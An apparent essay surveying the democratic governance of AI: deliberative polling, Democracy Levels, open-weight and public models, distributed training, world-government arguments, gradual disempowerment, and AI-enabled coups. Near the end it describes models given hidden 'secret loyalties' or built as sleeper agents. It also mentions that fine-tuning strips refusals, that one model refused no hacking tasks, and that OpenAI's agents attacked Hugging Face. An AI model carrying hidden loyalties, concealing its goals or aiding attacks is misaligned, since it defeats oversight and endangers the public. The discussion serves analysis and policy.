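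Both statements have majority support overall, but only statement one has it in both groups. The score can also reverse the ranking from a simple count. If all 100 people in the first group and 15 of the 50 in the second supported a third statement, it would have 77% support overall, more than statement one, but score only 0.30.

The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme result. A statement whose only vote is in favour gets 2/3 instead of 1, while one with no votes gets 1/2. As votes accumulate, the adjustment becomes negligible.

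Multiplying the groups' levels of agreement gives the smaller group as much influence as the larger one, so a majority cannot simply outvote it. That is attractive in a badly polarised society, but the method has drawbacks. Bland statements score well, because hardly anyone objects to an AI being "helpful". A statement that protects an unpopular minority may score badly because people dislike that minority, which is also why it needs protection. Scores also shrink as the number of groups rises. Agreement of 0.8 in every group gives 0.64 with two groups and 0.41 with four, so organisers should not compare scores from different exercises.

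The winning statements can become principles for training a model. Organisers remove duplicates and rewrite each statement as an instruction, such as "Choose the answer that is more open about uncertainty". During training, the model produces two answers to the same request, and an AI system picks the one that better fits the instruction. Developers then adjust the model's parameters to make such answers more likely. Anthropic tried a version of this in its 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI.

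The editing deserves more attention. Someone has to decide whether "respect all cultures" and "don't take sides on religion" are duplicates, and that decision can change what the model learns. Participants also learn much less than assembly members, because they may vote on a hundred statements without hearing from an expert. Seger and colleagues suggest that lighter methods like this, with participants chosen by lot, could suit less complex questions. These methods would be a poor way to decide how much risk of catastrophe is tolerable.

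### How much power changes hands

A company can run any of these procedures well and then ignore the result. To make this visible, Ovadya and colleagues grade how much decision-making power passes to a democratic process from whoever would otherwise decide alone. Their Democracy Levels are modeled on the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, in which control passes step by step from the driver to the machine. Their running example is a company's rules on how its AI may persuade people.

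| Level | Who makes the rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes them alone. |
| 1 | The company consults citizens when it likes, on a question it chooses, and interprets their recommendations. |
| 2 | Citizens write finished rules. These take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance. |
| 3 | Citizens' rules are binding, unless an agreed procedure finds that they cannot be carried out. |
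| 4 | A binding process also starts automatically under a stated condition, such as the planned release of a new model. |
| 5 | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when and how to run such processes. |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at Level 1, because it informed Anthropic's decisions. They think it might have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles, and Level 3 if it had bound itself to adopt them. Meta's Community Forums, which ask representative groups of people about AI, are also at Level 1.

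Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Its rulings on individual posts are at Level 4 because they are binding and routine, while its broader policy advice is at Level 1. Meta did not design the board to represent the public, so the Level 4 grade shows that a body can have a great deal of power on this scale without being especially democratic.

For that reason Ovadya and colleagues also ask how good the process is. They consider, for example, whether participants are representative and well informed, whether organised groups could manipulate the result, whether the company can legally bind itself, and whether outsiders are watching. Moving a poor process up the levels only commits everyone to worse decisions. A company can also use different levels for different subjects, or make a decision binding for two years and then review it.

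The step from Level 1 to Level 2 may matter most, because from Level 2 on, a company that rejects the public's answer must follow a procedure set in advance. The exception at Level 3 needs watching, because if the company's own staff decide what "cannot be carried out", they may treat anything expensive as impossible.

Even at Level 5, a company that hands its decisions to citizens is giving away power that the public never gave it. Erman and Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that tech companies may improve accountability and transparency but lack the right kind of authority to democratise global AI governance. A legislature could supply the missing authorisation by requiring companies to convene an assembly and respond to it, but only within its own country.

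Ovadya and colleagues argue against leaving everything to governments, because companies know their systems better and can act faster, and some governments are themselves undemocratic. They also expect sharing critical decisions to cost companies much less than antitrust action or a loss of public trust, but they give no figures. Two of them worked at Meta, and others worked at organisations that run or promote these processes.

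### Does AI need more participation?

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes having more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that this wider participation meets no real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions' work, and uses resources in a way that causes injustice. He also thinks it is morally short-sighted and the wrong remedy for the injustices that inspire it. He would rather make the agencies and officials who carry out public decisions more democratic.

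*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) answers several of these points. On legitimacy, Himmelreich holds that AI has sweeping effects only as part of an institution that already has power and has to justify it. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that search engines and social networks get their power from their algorithms, so there was no earlier institution to hold to account.

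Their answer on repetition applies well to the translator in Lima. Suppose an elected parliament requires every AI system to watermark its output. Parliament has not decided that companies may replace translators with watermarked machines. Laws always leave such gaps, and at present whoever builds or buys the system fills them. This argument is convincing up to a point, though parliament could also fill the gap by passing another law.

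Himmelreich's stronger objection is that the people AI is most likely to harm often lack the time, money and connections to take part, so a participatory process may give more influence to people who are already comfortable. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them to help govern AI systems rather than design them, because governing takes less work. Selecting participants by lot also helps, because organisers then approach people who would never have volunteered. Even with these measures the process is not cheap, and a government with a small budget might protect more people by hiring inspectors.

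Himmelreich is right that letting people vote on a biased hiring system will not necessarily make it fair. Wielinga and Buijsman think giving the injured groups real influence would probably help, but they concede that other remedies might work better. Their main argument is that people are entitled to a hearing whether or not it improves the result. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. Explaining the algorithm did not make it seem fairer, but letting the group discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of groups left it unchanged. Perhaps people value being heard, or perhaps they looked for a better division and realised there wasn't one. Either way, the improvement was in their sense of fairness, which a company could exploit by staging a discussion it did not intend to act on.

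Himmelreich's alternative is compatible with mini-publics, since an agency could convene one before writing a rule and then use its legal powers to enforce the rule. But it cannot help people abroad, because an American agency answers to Americans no matter how democratic it becomes.

Other sceptics doubt that the public should control something so technical. They argue that democracies are slow, changeable and vulnerable to misinformation. Zimmermann, in *How to really democratize AI*, accepts much of this but thinks control by corporate boards is worse, and wants to repair the institutions that keep citizens informed, including newsrooms. The claim that boards are worse is plausible for questions about values, such as what a chatbot should tell children. It is less obvious for technical questions, such as whether a data centre is secure. An assembly could set the security goal but would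 need engineers to judge whether a company had met it.

### Politics after the assembly goes home

Farrell and Han make a different objection in *AI and Democratic Publics*. They think mini-publics appeal to people in AI because they offer democracy without politics, in which calm individuals reason together and nobody has to organise, bargain or win. In real democracies, people work out what they want as members of parties, unions, churches and movements. They accept losing because they expect to face their opponents again and might win next time, but members of a mini-public go home after a few weekends and may never meet again.

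Farrell and Han prefer the example of the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donor families forced their way in. The groups had real and conflicting interests, since the weight given to a patient's age could decide who lived. After a decade they reached a compromise that most of them could accept.

It is a good example of lasting politics but a poor model for frontier AI, which would have changed many times in those ten years. Farrell and Han themselves accept that occasional deliberation can supplement political competition. The two can also do different jobs. For example, an assembly might recommend within a few months that AI companies compensate the translators whose work trained their models. The assembly would then dissolve, leaving a translators' union to spend years making the companies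 pay.

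## The case for spreading ownership and control of AI

Supporters of decentralisation argue that the surest check on concentrated power is for no single state or company to hold AI, because every other check depends on the holder obeying a rule or on someone being strong enough to enforce it. They therefore want to change who owns the models. Even if a translators' union made AI companies pay its members, for example, the companies would still own the models.

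A company with the only good model can raise its price, turn customers away and decide how it answers political questions. A government that controls the company can do the same. When the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June, a business in Lima that relied on them would have had nobody to appeal to, but it could have kept working if it had a comparable model on its own computers.

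Decentralisation also suits a divided world, because nobody has to wait for Washington and Beijing to agree. One city or university can begin alone.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model pays to train it, then publishes the parameters for anyone to download and run. A hospital can keep a copy that the developer cannot take back, run it on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building, and train it further on medical text.

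Open models can act as a check on the leading companies partly because they are only months behind closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Epoch AI found that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability.

Open models are further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag was six to seven months in October. Earlier in the year, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a similar lag. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

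The choice of test affects these numbers. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, sometimes by accident, so public tests may understate how far behind open models are. A four-month lag is also a larger gap in capability than it used to be. If the whole frontier is improving as fast as METR thinks Anthropic's models are, four months now bring nearly as much progress as eight months once did.

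### Copying from the leaders

Distillation makes it harder to tell whether countries can escape dependence on American AI models, even though Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. A developer distilling a stronger model might send it a million programming problems, keep the answers that work, and train its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's parameters, and it avoids much of the expensive trial and error that went into them.

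A short lag may therefore show how quickly followers can copy without showing much about how well they would do alone. If American companies found a way to block distillation, followers would have fewer good answers to train on.

Distillation cannot explain all of the followers' progress, because they still need chips, engineers and a capable model of their own to train. They also make discoveries. DeepSeek, for example, developed GRPO, a widely used method for training models to reason. We cannot tell from the lag alone how much of their progress comes from distillation and how much from their own work.

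People who download a model can keep using it for as long as they like, whatever happens to its developer, but they depend on someone else to train the next version.

### A public model from Switzerland

Governments could reduce that dependence through public AI, meaning models or computing facilities that are publicly funded, publicly accountable and open to general use. The best-known case is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report training the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on text in 1,811 languages. Training used up to 4,096 graphics chips and about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly seven times the ceiling in the Scher draft.

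Most open-weight developers publish only the parameters. The Swiss team also released its code, intermediate versions of the model and its data preparation scripts, so outsiders can check what went into the model. The team excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even when it was using copies made before the opt-out.

Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Apertus had more than four million downloads after a year, although its community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents, including sensitive papers from its migration office, and AI Singapore adapted it for Southeast Asian languages. But an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that works extensively with Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release.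 Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested it and decided it was not ready for clients.

The team released an improved version of Apertus in July 2026, and anyone can try it through an online service called the Public AI Inference Utility (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). One of the team's leaders told the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) that Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A migration office can use it to avoid depending on commercial suppliers, but it does not counterbalance OpenAI.

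Apertus is not fully independent either. To teach it how to handle controversial topics, the team wrote an 11-article Swiss AI Charter and had Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, score answers against it. The chips came from Nvidia, and SATW's *Compliant by design* says Switzerland was fortunate to buy them before the United States restricted their export.

The charter also shows that the public may have little say in AI described as "public". Hernández-Cano and colleagues surveyed 163 Swiss residents after writing it, and on average 97.3% of non-neutral responses agreed with its principles. Few people would oppose "clear, accurate, and useful responses". Respondents did not draft the articles or settle conflicts between them, and they ranked supporting collective decisions among the less important articles. This process is Level 1 at best on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues.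 The team plans to open the charter to wider participation.

Several countries could build a larger AI laboratory together than one could alone. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) discusses two models for this. One is CERN, the European particle physics centre, which its member governments pay for and run. The other is Intelsat, a consortium that began building a global satellite network in the 1960s. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment and use, but it also had a chamber in which each country had one vote.

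Bostrom doubts that a joint laboratory could match the speed of a company or keep secrets with staff from all over the world. It would not remove rivals either, just as Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union from creating its own satellite system, Intersputnik. These are good reasons to doubt that the laboratory would lead the AI race, but they matter less if its purpose is to give members a dependable model of their own.

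### Training on many people's machines

A public laboratory still has an owner who can close it. Distributed training is meant to avoid this by pooling computers that belong to different people. But the chips in a data centre constantly exchange huge amounts of data, and home internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the simplest method would need 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

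Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report a run that greatly reduced this traffic. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave without approval, and each round worked as follows:

1. Every participant started with the same copy of the model and trained it on its own share of the text for 30 steps.
2. Each then calculated how its parameters had changed and sent only the largest changes, 64 out of every 4,096, heavily rounded. It kept the remainder to add to later rounds. This made the messages more than 146 times smaller.
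3. A checking program tested whether the changes improved the model. Participants lost points if their changes helped more with other text than with the text they were supposed to use, which suggested that they had copied someone else's work.
4. Everyone averaged the accepted changes, updated their copies and began again.

The finished model has 72 billion parameters and scored about the same on a set of standard tests as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) calls it "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

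Engineers estimate training compute at about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word. Covenant-72B used 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That is roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes a run with a bigger model, but parameter count alone does not show which run used more compute.

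Participation was also more limited than "anyone" implies. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and Import AI counts only about 20 participants. Macrocosmos, a competitor, puts the cost at around $50 an hour, or $36,000 a month. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes a more accessible run, in which 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. By the same formula, that run used about one-eighteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B.

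Epoch AI found that distributed training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends held, distributed runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up within the decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. It adds that if rules rely on training happening in large data centres, distributed runs limit what regulators can control, even when those runs are well behind the frontier.

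People can help train an AI model without having a say in how it is made. Covenant-72B's organisers chose its design and training text, while participants supplied computing power for a reward.

### Rules made where people use AI

Many people will encounter AI at a clinic or a benefits office. In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) want more decisions about AI to be made locally, an approach they call AI localism. They argue that local people know how a system will affect them, that trust grows when residents can see and influence a decision, and that AI systems work better with a community's informal consent. They also want citizens' assemblies to be close to an authority that can carry out their recommendations.

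They argue against a global citizens' assembly on AI because no public authority with enforcement powers exists at that level. They point to an earlier global assembly on climate, which produced seven one-sentence statements and, in their view, no easily identifiable concrete effect. Chwalisz runs an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, so her doubts about a global one on AI carry some weight.

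A database cited by Verhulst and Chwalisz contains 153 examples of AI localism. In one case, the London borough of Camden asked a representative panel of residents to respond to examples of how the council might use data and AI. Their answers shaped a charter that guides the council's use of both, and Camden has promised to revise the charter through further panels, according to The GovLab's *AI Localism in Action* (2025). New York City started or completed 31 of the 37 actions in its AI plan within a year.

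Local rules are backed by an authority, unlike most global declarations. Camden can refuse to buy a system that its residents distrust, but it cannot decide what a company trains in California.

### Three wider programmes

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He would speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that resists hacking. If ordinary people are harder to harm, they need a powerful protector less, and society can safely leave more technology in many hands. This depends on defences arriving first, and Buterin conceded in a 2025 follow-up that they might not. He suggested giving international bodies the ability to cut the world's AI computing power temporarily in an emergency.

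*Plurality* (2024), by the economist Glen Weyl, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang and many contributors, focuses more on how people make decisions together. It advocates using tools such as Polis and quadratic voting to help people cooperate across their differences. In quadratic voting, each person receives a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on an issue costs *n*² credits. Someone with 100 credits could cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four. People can therefore show how much they care about an issue, but each extra vote costs more than the last. A translator could put most of her credits into a proposal on AI and copyright and ignore the rest. The system needs reliable identity checks, because a person who split 100 credits between two identities could cast 14 votes on one issue instead of ten.

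Bostrom proposes Open Global Investment, in which one or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. The host government would still regulate the companies but would promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks that existing property law is sturdier than any institution invented for the purpose, and that rivals with a stake in the leading company would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

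Bostrom compares this with an American government project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's people. He puts the Gini coefficient of world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. An American project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake.

These figures don't distinguish between money and power, but Bostrom's own example does. Class A shares would carry one vote each and Class C shares 1,000. If a company issued 990 Class A shares and ten Class C shares, all with the same claim on profits, the Class C owners would get 1% of the profits and 91% of the votes. Even without special shares, the rich would have most of the influence. Bostrom admits that people in poorer countries would have very little, but argues that they would have even less under the realistic alternatives. He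 suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them.

### Who would have a vote

| Approach | Who decides what to build | What the translator in Lima could do |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | The developer; each user controls only a copy | Change her own copy |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions, which answer indirectly to Swiss voters | Use and inspect the model |
| Joint public laboratory | Member governments, possibly with votes weighted by contribution | Vote for Peru's government, if Peru joined |
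| Distributed training | The organisers of each run | Contribute computing power, if she could afford the hardware |
| AI localism | Developers; residents influence how local bodies use the results | Vote for her city's council or join a panel |
| Defensive acceleration | Whoever funds or invents the defences | Benefit from them |
| Plurality | Members of each community that adopts its methods | Vote in any community that includes her |
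| Open Global Investment | Shareholders, within the host country's laws | Buy shares, if she had savings |

The translator can count on a vote only on how public bodies in her own city use AI. Most of the other approaches give her access to the technology or a way to buy influence, so they would democratise its use, development or profits much more than its governance.

### Nobody can recall a released model

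Spreading control of AI can also spread the means of doing harm. A developer that keeps its model closed can add safeguards, block suspicious users or switch the model off if it finds that the model can help people make a virus. It can do none of these things once it has published the parameters. Anyone can then give a copy a little more training on examples of obeying requests until it stops refusing them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of Apertus, and they leave protection against manipulative requests to whoever offers the model to the public.

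People hardly need to tamper with some open models to misuse them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses.

Programmers often publish a repair to software before users receive the update. In October, Epoch AI showed that a successor, GLM 5.3, could read such repairs to the Firefox browser, work out which weaknesses they fixed, and produce working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could use the same method on people still waiting for an update.

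Wider access also raises the chance that somebody will misuse a model. Suppose each organisation with a very dangerous model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster that year is about 0.5% with five such organisations and 63% with 1,000.

Governments would find it hard to intervene because, as *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) points out, most AI policy has assumed that large companies will keep running the systems in enormous data centres. Published models also weaken any limit on development, because people can improve them without inspectors knowing.

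The objection is strongest against publishing a dangerous model's parameters and barely applies to local rules. A joint laboratory or a widely owned company could keep its parameters secure while many people voted on their use. Bostrom describes a way to share physical control, in which several countries hold digital keys and data centres run only while enough of them keep sending approval. To stop the data centres, a large enough group of countries would have to withhold approval.

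### The dangers of leaving AI in a few hands

Supporters of openness reply that concentrating control of AI can be catastrophic too. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bomb, and that Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. A government or company with far better AI than everyone else could be just as secretive, and might use it to seize power. Even a well-meaning one could build a mistake into a system that everybody depended on.

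Keeping a model closed also offers less protection than it seems to. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance led by the United States, warned organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes their reasoning to be that governments can no longer restrict powerful hacking abilities to people with good intentions, and he agrees. If open models match closed ones after six or seven months, withholding a model gives defenders about that long to prepare. Companies can use that time to find software weaknesses with the closed model and deliver repairs faster, but it is much too short to improve ventilation in every school or build new vaccine factories.

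The evidence on harm is still incomplete because tests measure what a model can do and whether it refuses, but not how many people use it to cause harm or how many of them would have failed without it. Closed models are not safe by default either, as was clear when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Investigators could help settle the question by recording which models attackers used and comparing the number of attacks before and after major releases.

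The evidence that open models spread power is also weaker than Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) might suggest. The article lists advantages such as easier collaboration and the freedom to adapt the models. Those benefits are real, but a small number of companies still choose what to train next and could stop publishing their models at any time.

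There is a strong case for openly releasing a model like Apertus, which is good at translation and well behind the frontier. But if a model could help a small group kill millions of people, the case for withholding its parameters is stronger, because a release cannot be undone. General-purpose models do not always fit clearly into one of these two groups, so someone has to decide which ones to release. At present the developer decides, even though a release affects every country. A public body could make that decision instead and leave most models open, but it would have authority only over developers in its own country.

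## The case that partial measures will fail

If one country stops its developers from releasing a dangerous model, a developer elsewhere can still release a similar one. Some pessimists conclude that only a world authority could be enough. Others worry instead that people could lose control over governments even if states cooperate well. A world authority would concentrate power, which this second group wants to keep dispersed.

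### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If it had needed only glass, metal and a battery, many cities would probably have been destroyed.

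His argument has five premises:

1. If technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.
2. Under present conditions, states cannot reliably stop every small group from doing what nearly everyone condemns. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Many people act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
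3. Nobody can realistically stop all technological development. Secrecy, deterrence, control of materials and efforts to change people's motives each work against only some dangers.
4. General protection therefore requires extremely effective policing within states and a global authority that can settle the gravest conflicts between them.
5. Both take years to build, and the warning might come days before the disaster.

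Bostrom concludes that there is a reason to build strong preventive policing and global governance in advance, in case someone invents a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The more likely such an invention is, the stronger the reason. He calls it an open question whether one will be invented, and he does not judge whether the benefits of such governance would outweigh its dangers. Pessimists who say that only a world authority will do must therefore add the premises that advanced AI is a black ball and that the authority would be less dangerous than the AI.

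Bostrom earlier used the term "singleton" for a world with one decision-making body at the top. The body must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, but it need not be democratic. It could be an elected world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. For the vulnerable-world argument, he accepts that one dominant superpower could impose the necessary measures on everyone else. The translator in Lima might be safer in such a world without having a vote in it.

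### When one defector is enough

Suppose 100 organisations could each build a model capable of causing a worldwide catastrophe, and each has a 10% chance of causing one in any given year, independently of the others. Without any rules, a catastrophe within the year is almost certain. If an agreement perfectly restrains 95 of them, the remaining five still create a 41% chance of catastrophe in the first year and 93% over five years. The agreement gains some time, but it fails unless the last five join or somebody uses that time to build a defence. A real agreement might do worse, because the organisations that refuse to join are probably the more reckless ones.

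The same 95% coverage works well when harm grows with the number of defectors. If a catastrophe happened only when half of the 100 organisations behaved badly, the remaining five could not cause it. Without a threshold, restraining 95 of 100 equal polluters still removes 95% of the pollution. AI poses both kinds of problem. The harm from chatbot fraud mostly adds up case by case, while a single engineered pandemic could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

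Bostrom applies similar reasoning to individuals. He estimates that halving the number of people who would destroy civilisation if they could would cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe. Halving their number helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. If the number required is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold ranges between one and a million, the
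chance of this is about 5%, because a halving covers about 0.3 of one range on a logarithmic scale.

Frontier AI requires enormous data centres, so there are still few potential defectors, unlike with a bomb that anyone could make from glass and metal. Bostrom describes a race to superintelligence as a case where a few powerful actors have bad incentives, and he thinks more peaceful attitudes in even a few states could help a great deal in such cases. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore achieve most of what pessimists want from a world authority, at least until better algorithms let small groups train dangerous models, which is the loss of options that Barnett describes.

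The Cold War is evidence for both sides. The superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them and still kept most of their weapons, which suggests that fear alone does not produce cooperation. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Bostrom cites one estimate that nuclear war between the superpowers was more likely than not. He notes that other scholars think the danger was always very low, and we cannot tell who is right from a single case.

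### A government with nothing outside it

In 1795, Immanuel Kant feared that a single power over all nations would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, because laws lose their force as a government's range increases. He still considered a world republic the ideal, but he preferred a federation of free states under the conditions of his time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006).

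In a 2005 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Germany's ended in military defeat, while the Soviet and Chinese regimes became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. To last, a regime needs successors who still believe in it, but as long as free countries exist, it has to expose future leaders to foreign ideas or fall behind its rivals. Caplan worries that a totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could neither lose a war nor fall behind.

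Caplan put a 5% chance on a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and then lasting at least a thousand more. He also warned, in Econlib (2008), that uniting the world against some danger might be worse than the danger, though he added that readers frightened by his chapter were taking him too seriously. The 5% is a guess that includes futures in which no world government ever forms, so the risk would be higher if governments did create one.

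People under a world government would also have no other country to move to. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* stresses that they could not "vote with their feet" against bad policies. Most people find it hard to emigrate even now, but those who stay at home also benefit when others can leave, because exiles can publish what a government bans and people can compare their own country with its neighbours.

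The policing that Bostrom describes adds to these fears. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He recognises that people could use such a system to oppress others, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

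### Limited mandates and federal designs

Supporters reply that a world authority need not look like a national government. Bostrom's argument requires only the power to prevent devastation, which would leave schools, taxes and most trade to the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to divide power further. Thomas Pogge would split the final say between a global body and states, depending on the subject. Iris Marion Young would keep everyday government local and have separate global bodies for matters such as security and the environment. Alexander Wendt thinks a world state could do without a single leader or a single army. Daniel Deudney rejects any hierarchy and would have states restrain one another.

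These designs would make it harder for one faction to capture everything, but they bring back some of the original problem. A state that keeps its own army may be able to defy the rules, and any body strong enough to overcome that army could also abuse its position. AI also makes it harder to keep an authority's mandate limited. If most firms and ministries come to depend on AI, whoever decides which systems may run will have power over all those firms and ministries. Restricting the authority to very large training runs would be safer, but it would leave out dangerous models already in circulation.

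The most practical objection is that nobody knows how to create such an authority in time. Rousseau thought only a revolution could establish even a European federation, and that it might do more harm in a moment than it would prevent for ages. A superpower that tried to impose such an authority on a nuclear-armed rival could start the war the authority was meant to prevent. If the great powers will not consent within the next few years, partial measures are the only ones available. The vulnerable-world argument is a reason to reject them only if they make a stronger arrangement less likely later. Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial fixes in the most dangerous fields.

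### When governments no longer need people

Even if states cooperate and prevent every AI catastrophe, companies and ministries could still replace their staff with AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this alone could end people's influence over the institutions that govern them, without a coup or an AI rebellion.

People influence governments deliberately, for example by voting and protesting. They also influence them without trying, because governments need them. A state that neglects its workers collects less tax, and soldiers may refuse to fire on their own neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. They expect AI to weaken it as follows:

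1. AI does more and more work better and more cheaply than people. Firms that keep people in charge lose customers to firms that do not, and states fear falling behind other states in the same way.
2. Governments collect less tax from wages and more from the profits that AI generates.
3. AI takes over much of the work of the police and the army. Fewer officers are in a position to refuse an order, and the state gets better at stopping protests before they grow.
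4. Ignoring the public becomes cheaper. Companies meanwhile use their new wealth to influence laws and opinion, which speeds up the replacement of people.

If a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending and 20% from AI companies, a general strike that halves the revenue from work and spending costs it 40% of its total revenue. If the two shares are reversed, the same strike costs it only 10%. Elections might go on as before, but if the government ignored the result, voters could put less pressure on it by striking.

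Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These states need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in many countries also have considerable political influence, although they no longer work or serve in the army. Strong institutions can evidently survive citizens' loss of economic leverage. But Norway's government still needs Norwegian police, soldiers and clerks, whereas AI might replace all of them. No past state has been in that position, so historical cases cannot settle whether the theory is right.

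Paying everyone an income from AI profits would prevent poverty but wouldn't restore this influence, because people would depend for their living on a state that no longer needed them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue partly to support human participation, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, making democratic procedures faster and more representative, and developing AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

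*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An agreement to slow AI down would interrupt that progress and give legislatures time to protect their powers. Cooperation between states would also help because a country that kept people in charge might otherwise fall behind those that did not. So the remedies would probably fail without international agreement, though agreement alone is not enough to prevent this kind of decline.

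### Seizing power with AI

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers who go along with his orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle and let a very small group, or one person, take over an established democracy. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They describe three dangers:

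- **Singular loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Secret loyalty.** A company's chief executive has AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation passes it on, until a military buys robots that carry it. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goal until they get a chance to act on it.
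- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan the takeover, design weapons or hack the army's machines.

Coup plotters might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, have several independent groups test whether they do, and search models and their training data for secret loyalties. They also want security strong enough to stop senior executives as well as outsiders. Developers should share their best systems with several independent parties, so that no one has exclusive access and the weights don't have to be released openly. Governments should require these measures by law, give legislatures their own technical staff, buy military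 AI from several suppliers, and make sure that no single person commands enough military AI to stage a coup.

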